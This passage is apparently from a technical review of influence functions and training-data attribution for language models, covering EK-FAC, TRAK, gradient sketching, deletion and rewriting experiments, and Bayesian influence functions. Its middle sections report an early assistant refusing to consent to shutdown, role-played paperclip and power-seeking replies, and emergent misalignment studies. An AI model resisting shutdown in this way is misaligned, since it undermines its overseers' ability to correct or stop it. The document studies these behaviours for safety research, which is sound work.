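| Problem | Bae and colleagues | Schioppa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has many minima | Warm-start gap | Consider only the nearest suitable point |
| The Hessian has no usable inverse | Proximity gap, caused by damping | Hold the flat directions fixed |
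| Training stopped early | Non-convergence gap | Look for a point with the same gradient as before |
| The inverse is inaccurate | Solver error | Use a better solver |
| The effect is not proportional to the weight | Linearisation error, usually small | No repair, so predictions soon expire |

The two approaches can give the same result for early stopping. In the example with the guess of 5, the point with the same gradient as before is also 3.33. TracIn leaves out how one training step affects later ones, and Bae and colleagues have no counterpart to this omission.

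Both results in the last row can be true, because the experiments differed. Bae and colleagues found the error small, but they measured it inside the PBRF, where two penalties keep the model from drifting, and they changed the weight of one image among 6,000. Schioppa and colleagues, who blame the error for the failure of long-range predictions, let ordinary training continue and used a much larger weight change.

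### EK-FAC approximates every direction

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted the PBRF as their target and scaled the calculation to Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and so never has negative eigenvalues. EK-FAC is an approximation of this matrix that takes less compute.

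It begins by treating the layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Even one block is far too big. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. But the gradient of the weights at one token (a word or piece of a word) is the product of two short vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. If these vary independently, the block $G$ splits into two small matrices:

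$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $S$. In this example $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole block.

The independence assumption is crude, especially for text, where the gradients at different tokens in a sequence are related. EK-FAC therefore keeps the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ but replaces the eigenvalues with the average squared gradient along each eigenvector, using gradients summed over the whole sequence. It then adds a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue to each eigenvalue as damping, and divides by the damped eigenvalues to compute the score, as in the Arnoldi method.

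In the two-direction example, the average of the curvatures 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so damping adds a tenth of that, 0.505, to each. The flat direction now contributes about 1.65 to the score, compared with 10 in the exact calculation and nothing under Arnoldi iteration. Arnoldi iteration drops all but a few directions, whereas EK-FAC keeps them all but uses a less exact approximation of the matrix.

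Even if the inverse takes little compute, the method still needs a gradient for every training sequence. Computing these gradients for a full pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, and would have to be repeated for every query. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that they could hold many in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them in one pass. They could still search only a fraction of the corpus.

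They validated the scores by measuring their Pearson correlation with the PBRF over 500 random training points. The tests covered simple networks on regression tasks and MNIST-style images, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA in every case and ran orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than a plain product of gradients. The PBRF for the language model was itself an estimate from many steps of optimisation, and they did not run this check on the 52-billion-parameter model, which is 64 times larger.

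So there is good evidence that EK-FAC computes its formula well, at least up to 810 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand. They expect it to miss changes that require several layers to develop together, such as the formation of complex circuits, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network as linear.

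### TRAK predicts the average retrained model

Park and colleagues took a different target, the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. TRAK turns the network into a model for which influence functions already work well. Near the trained parameters, it treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters. For classification, this makes the network a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. A random projection shrinks each gradient to a short vector $\phi$, and a simplified version of the one-step Newton approximation gives the scores. Finally, TRAK averages over $M$ models trained on different random subsets:

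$$\tau_i = \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \phi_m(z_{\text{query}})^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_m(z_i)\Big]\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M (1-p_{m,i})\Big]$$

The rows of $\Phi_m$ are the short vectors of all the training examples, and $p_{m,i}$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the correct label of example $i$. The factor $1-p_{m,i}$ gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. TRAK's $\phi$ comes from the gradient of the model's output (the log-odds of the correct label), and multiplying it by $-(1-p)$ gives the gradient of the loss, which an ordinary influence function uses. With a single model, TRAK is therefore very close to an influence function in a compressed space. Averaging over models is meant to make its predictions apply to a typical training run.

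In 2023, TRAK matched the linear datamodeling scores of methods that train thousands of models, using only a handful. Park and colleagues applied it to image classifiers, to the language models BERT and mT5, and to CLIP, which links images with text. They acknowledged that TRAK's accuracy depends on its linear approximation, which they expected to hold for larger models. MAGIC has since scored far higher on the same test than TRAK and other earlier methods, but it requires much more computation per query.

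TRAK's compression step has lasted better. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) still describes random projection combined with a curvature estimate as one of the strongest baselines. Its method reduces the computation needed for projection by exploiting the many zeros in a single example's gradient and discarding most of the remaining entries. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it compressed gradients up to 165% faster than the previous best method. The evidence for its accuracy at that size is weaker because it consists of influential examples that look relevant to the query.

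### What compression and missing layers do to the scores

A random projection roughly preserves the distances between gradients. Hu and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully guarantee accurate influence scores, because the inverse curvature comes between the two gradients in the formula. Grosse and colleagues also worried that projecting onto a few directions might lose too much, because dividing by the curvature makes most directions about equally important.

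Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, tested gradient compression without the inverse Hessian. His reference score was the dot product of two full gradients, which requires neither the Hessian nor retraining. He chose it because it is simple and because more elaborate methods, including TRAK, build on it.

Many researchers save memory by using the gradient of only one layer. Schioppa fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared single-layer scores with full-gradient scores for 4,096 pairs of examples. The correlation was 0.16 for the token embeddings and 0.75, 0.89, 0.90, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.38 for layers 1 to 6. In BART, another language model, the single-layer correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. Sketching the gradient of all GPT-2's layers down to 8,192 numbers gave a correlation of 0.98.

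Schioppa's sketches avoid storing a huge random matrix. One version, AFFD, flips the signs of random entries in a gradient, mixes all the entries with a fast transform, multiplies them by random numbers, mixes them again, and keeps as many as the user wants. It took about 210 milliseconds per gradient whatever the sketch size, while TRAK's projection slowed from 359 milliseconds for a sketch of 4,096 numbers to 15.5 seconds for one of 262,144.

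Schioppa's layer results give a reason to check what EK-FAC loses by omitting attention, but they don't provide an estimate of the loss. Schioppa tested one layer at a time, whereas Grosse and colleagues used all the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. A full gradient product is the sum of the products for each part of the network. If the MLP layers supplied two-thirds of the variation in the scores, independently of the rest, their total would have a correlation of 0.82 with the full score. The true share could be higher or lower, and dividing by the curvature would change it again.

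The effect of leaving out layers also depends on the task. In the 2021 translation test, using only the last three decoder layers cut Arnoldi's average precision from 54.4 to 28.5. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using the top tenth of the parameters instead of all of them raised Arnoldi's average precision from 57.0 to 64.4.

Schioppa also used sketches to study the Hessian during fine-tuning. Negative eigenvalues shrank relative to positive ones in BART and the large version of GPT-2, but stayed comparatively large in the BERT variant RoBERTa. EK-FAC cannot represent this negative curvature.

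In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared curvature approximations without relying on the PBRF. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. For queries that only the model with the full data got right, they checked whether the top-scoring sentences came from the removed set. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the corrected eigenvalues, did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

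This supports using curvature, but the scores were far from perfect. On the largest grammar model, the share of the top ten sentences that contained the construction reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search for reflexives found the right sentences every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. The researchers trained with only one random seed, and they tested whether the scores found relevant sentences, not whether they predicted how much each one matters. Correcting the eigenvalues brought no clear improvement, but the researchers used compressed gradients, which Grosse and colleagues did not.

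## Whether attribution explains what a language model does

If an AI assistant asks not to be switched off, it may be repeating a passage from its training data, imitating a kind of character found there, or reasoning that being switched off would stop it from reaching a goal. A reader cannot tell which from the reply alone. Grosse and colleagues proposed influence functions as further evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that if a model splices together old text, the training sequences that most influenced the reply should express nearly the same thoughts. If those sequences share only a theme with the reply, that would suggest the model has learned more abstract concepts.

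### The shutdown reply

In the best-known example, a user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, and said it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million training sequences, or about five billion tokens, for those that most raised the probability of this reply in each of several pretrained models of different sizes.

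In the model with 810 million parameters, all the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news report about an Israeli governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing". In the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave. The second was about a man close to death in a desert. These passages share few words with the reply but share its theme of wanting to go on existing.

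Other queries showed the same trend. For a word problem about selling clips, the small model's most influential sequences included texts that repeated stray words and a legal text about the clips on a lift cable, while the large model's top sequences worked through mathematical problems. The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translations. In the largest, they influenced the translations as much as they influenced the English original, according to Grosse's talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*.

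The published examples look somewhat tidier than the raw rankings because Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. These sequences often seemed irrelevant, but the researchers do not know whether they reflect errors in the method or real influence.

In two more queries, the assistant played a dangerous AI, once by planning to make paperclips until resources ran out and once by saying that it wanted power. The large model's most influential training sequences were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI, and many of those for the first query discussed the paperclip scenario. Grosse adds in the talk that the same question about staplers did not produce this sort of plan. A system that reasoned from goals to resources should treat staplers much like paperclips, so this check is at least as good evidence of imitation as the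 influence scores are.

Grosse and colleagues call their results weak evidence against planning. They saw no influential sequences about complex plans, but a general ability to plan could come from many examples that each contribute a little, none of which would rank among the most influential. Their method also cannot represent the formation of complex circuits, which might well be how a network learns to plan. So one would expect roughly the same absence of planning texts whether or not the model can plan.

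For ordinary replies, too, influence was spread across many training sequences. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. The researchers plotted scores for eight queries to the largest model, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of them. Scores above 0.1 were rare. The Hal scene is therefore one small contribution among many. The search could find direct copying. For six famous quotations, the top sequences always contained the quotation. Grosse and colleagues found no such matches for typical replies.

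Their best-supported finding is about word order. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence dropped, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference. The remaining influence came from the name alone, so the model would have learned nothing about the presidency. Other researchers later fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and found that it did no better than chance in the other. This result, now known as the reversal curse, confirmed through actual training what the influence scores had suggested.

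The shutdown result has no such confirmation, and it concerns a different model from the one that gave the reply. The assistant was larger than any of the four models in the study and had been fine-tuned, whereas the researchers scored pretraining data in pretrained models. At best, the scores show how a pretrained model became able to produce such a reply, not why the assistant produced it. This matters for safety because Grosse expects that if a model ever schemes against its developers, fine-tuning will probably be the cause.

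Anyone who treats a list of top-ranked training examples as an explanation assumes that the examples contain whatever produced the behaviour, that other sound methods would give a similar list, and that changing the examples would change the behaviour. Researchers tested all three assumptions in 2026.

### What the top-ranked examples contain

When Sindlinger and colleagues tested small models, many of the top-ranked sentences did not contain the construction or fact the researchers were looking for. Most of the sentences retrieved for grammar were still indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". The sentences retrieved for facts were less closely related. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such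 as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as a city and a date, which ranked high partly because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length.

Some of these may not be errors. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two things, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by less than four percentage points, from about 20%. The models evidently got many of these answers right in some other way, perhaps by learning which answers are common. A sentence that mentions only Paris may therefore have made "Paris" a more likely answer. But then a high score does not mean that the sentence states the fact, and someone who reads the ten highest-scoring sentences may still not learn where the fact came from.

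The test also gave the methods a comparison that is rarely available in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical wrong one. For two of the four constructions, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. Grosse and colleagues had to rank by the shutdown reply alone, since it has no obvious counterpart that differs only in the wish to continue existing. The difficulty remains in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

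Part of the problem is the query itself. The loss on a reply depends on every word in it, so a training example can score highly by matching incidental wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced this loss with a measurement of the trait they wanted to explain. They took a direction $v$ in the model's activations (the numbers that one of its layers computes) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and asked how training examples affect the activation along it. With the sign convention used for the influence function, the score is

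$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{query}},\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

where $a$ is the vector of activations. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would strengthen the trait.

In one case, a model trained on harmful opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic. The ordinary influence function gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence gave higher scores to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which fit the model's harmful trait much better.

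But researchers have to choose the trait and find its direction beforehand. To separate imitation from planning in the shutdown reply, they would need a direction that reliably responds to planning. If they had one, they could measure it directly while the model wrote the reply, and would need attribution less.

### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of scoring training examples. The methods drew on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents in each case.

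Methods that used different kinds of information ranked the documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This is unsurprising because word overlap and text similarity don't measure the effect of training. A bigger problem for influence functions is that their rankings also had a negligible correlation with those of plain gradient similarity, even though the two methods differ only in the inverse Hessian.

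Schoenegger and Roth qualify this result with another test. For each query, they trained a simple classifier to use one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The classifier predicted well when both methods were gradient-based, so they suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the whole ranking.

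A less comfortable explanation is that the two methods rank examples in roughly opposite orders for some queries. The classifier's only input was the difference between the two scores, and it learned a separate weight for each query, which could be negative. If two methods order 75% of pairs in opposite ways, the classifier can reach 75% accuracy by learning to reverse the first method's answer. If the rankings had agreed on 75% of pairs for every query, their Kendall rank correlation would have been 0.5, well above zero. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the rankings mostly agree for some queries and are mostly reversed for others. Someone using one method in place of the other could then mistake the most harmful examples for the most helpful ones.

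Kowal and colleagues found more agreement between ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence, with correlations of 0.37–0.45 on three of their four datasets. With correlations this low, the two methods' lists of top examples can still differ greatly. The disagreement does not show which method is wrong, so choosing between them requires changing the data and seeing what happens.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

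In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the same training examples in several ways. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then selected the 2.5% of examples that should most strengthen this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most weaken it. In separate runs they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

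Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights did not help. Rewriting their responses worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses attempted an answer. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

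The timing of the effect depended on which examples the researchers rewrote. Rewriting examples that already supported the behaviour often caused a large early shift that then faded. Rewriting examples that opposed it could have an effect that grew slowly and continued to grow late in training, although Gemma3-4B did not follow this pattern. Either group could therefore appear to have the larger effect if they were compared at only one checkpoint.

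Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests on the 7-billion-parameter model. WJB-Harmful and HarmBench test responses to harmful requests, and XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless ones. Higher is better on all three. "Selected" examples are those with the highest predicted support for refusing:

| Change | Examples | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
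|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Selected | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to comply | Selected | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Double the weight | Selected | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Delete | Selected | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
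| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly support refusal made the model slightly less safe on both tests of harmful requests, and deleting them did less damage than deleting random examples. Rewriting examples had large effects, but its benefit came with many more refusals of harmless requests. On WJB-Harmful, selecting examples by score also made little difference, since rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much harm as rewriting the selected ones.

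Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify good places to intervene, even where reweighting has little effect. That is useful for steering a model, and it fits Schioppa and colleagues' success in correcting errors with a few steps of training on influential examples. But explaining a behaviour by saying that certain examples caused it implies that the behaviour would have been weaker without them, and deleting the examples tests this. Rewriting them gives the model something new to learn, so its success is little evidence of what the original examples did.

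Deletion probably had a weak effect partly because the training examples were redundant. Suppose 10,000 examples teach a model to decline unanswerable questions, and any 1,000 would be enough. Deleting the 2,500 with the highest scores would change almost nothing, but an influence function would add up their separate effects and predict a large change. The length of training may also have mattered. Each test involved a full run of fine-tuning, and Schioppa and colleagues found that predictions from one checkpoint lose accuracy well before the end of a run.

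Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), report the same difficulty for a wider range of habits, including bold formatting and a liberal lean. They tried many standard attribution methods, and removing the data these methods picked out often had very little effect. The result for bold text is in dispute, because a reader of their post found in a quick replication that removing the bold formatting from the right data did help.

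Deletion worked well in Kowal and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models substantially less "evil", and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on all of them.

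The difference probably comes from the data. Half of each of their datasets was harmful by design, so the bad behaviour had one obvious source that the researchers could remove. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, many kinds of examples may produce the same behaviour. Kowal and colleagues tested one such set, OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the safest 5% gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

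However, the method that chose this 5% measured how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction. It was not an influence function, since it used no gradients or Hessian, and it ran about 20 times faster. So successful filtering does not by itself show that influence estimates are accurate. Gradient methods did better when the harmful data looked unlike the behaviour it caused, as when mistakes in mathematics made a model "evil". In such cases, the faster method sometimes failed completely.

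### The case for Bayesian influence functions

Timaeus, an AI safety research group, takes a more hopeful view. Its researchers argue that current alignment methods control a model's behaviour mainly through the choice of training data, so developers will need better ways to trace how data leads to behaviour. They see the inverse Hessian as a central weakness of influence functions and have developed a replacement.

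*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduces the method. Instead of calculating how one set of parameters would shift, it samples many nearby sets that also have a low loss. For each sample, it records the loss on the training example and the loss on the query. If the two tend to rise and fall together, learning the example should also help with the query. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives the definition in one line:

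$$\text{BIF}(z, z_{\text{query}}) = -\operatorname{Cov}_\theta\big[L(z,\theta),\,L(z_{\text{query}},\theta)\big]$$

The formula follows from the sampling, which makes parameters with a lower training loss more likely to appear. Extra weight on $z$ makes parameters that fit $z$ well more likely, and the average loss on the query then changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance.

When the loss is a quadratic bowl, this agrees with the classical formula. The samples have variance $1/h$ along a direction with curvature $h$, so they vary little along steep directions and a lot along flat ones. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and gradients of 1, the covariance is $0.1 + 10 = 10.1$, the same as the exact score. In practice, the method also pulls the samples towards the trained parameters. A pull of strength $\gamma$ changes the variance to $1/(h+\gamma)$, which is what damping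 does. The two approaches differ when the loss is not quadratic, because the samples reflect its actual shape near the trained parameters.

The method works at any checkpoint, so researchers can follow how an example's influence changes during training. Luo and colleagues did this and found that their rewritten responses scored higher than the originals throughout fine-tuning. Timaeus's researchers acknowledge that the method handles large models better than large datasets and that they are still learning how to set up the sampling.

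Bayesian scores are about as accurate as EK-FAC scores on retraining benchmarks. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to choose the examples whose deletion had little effect, so there is no evidence yet that Bayesian scores would choose better ones.
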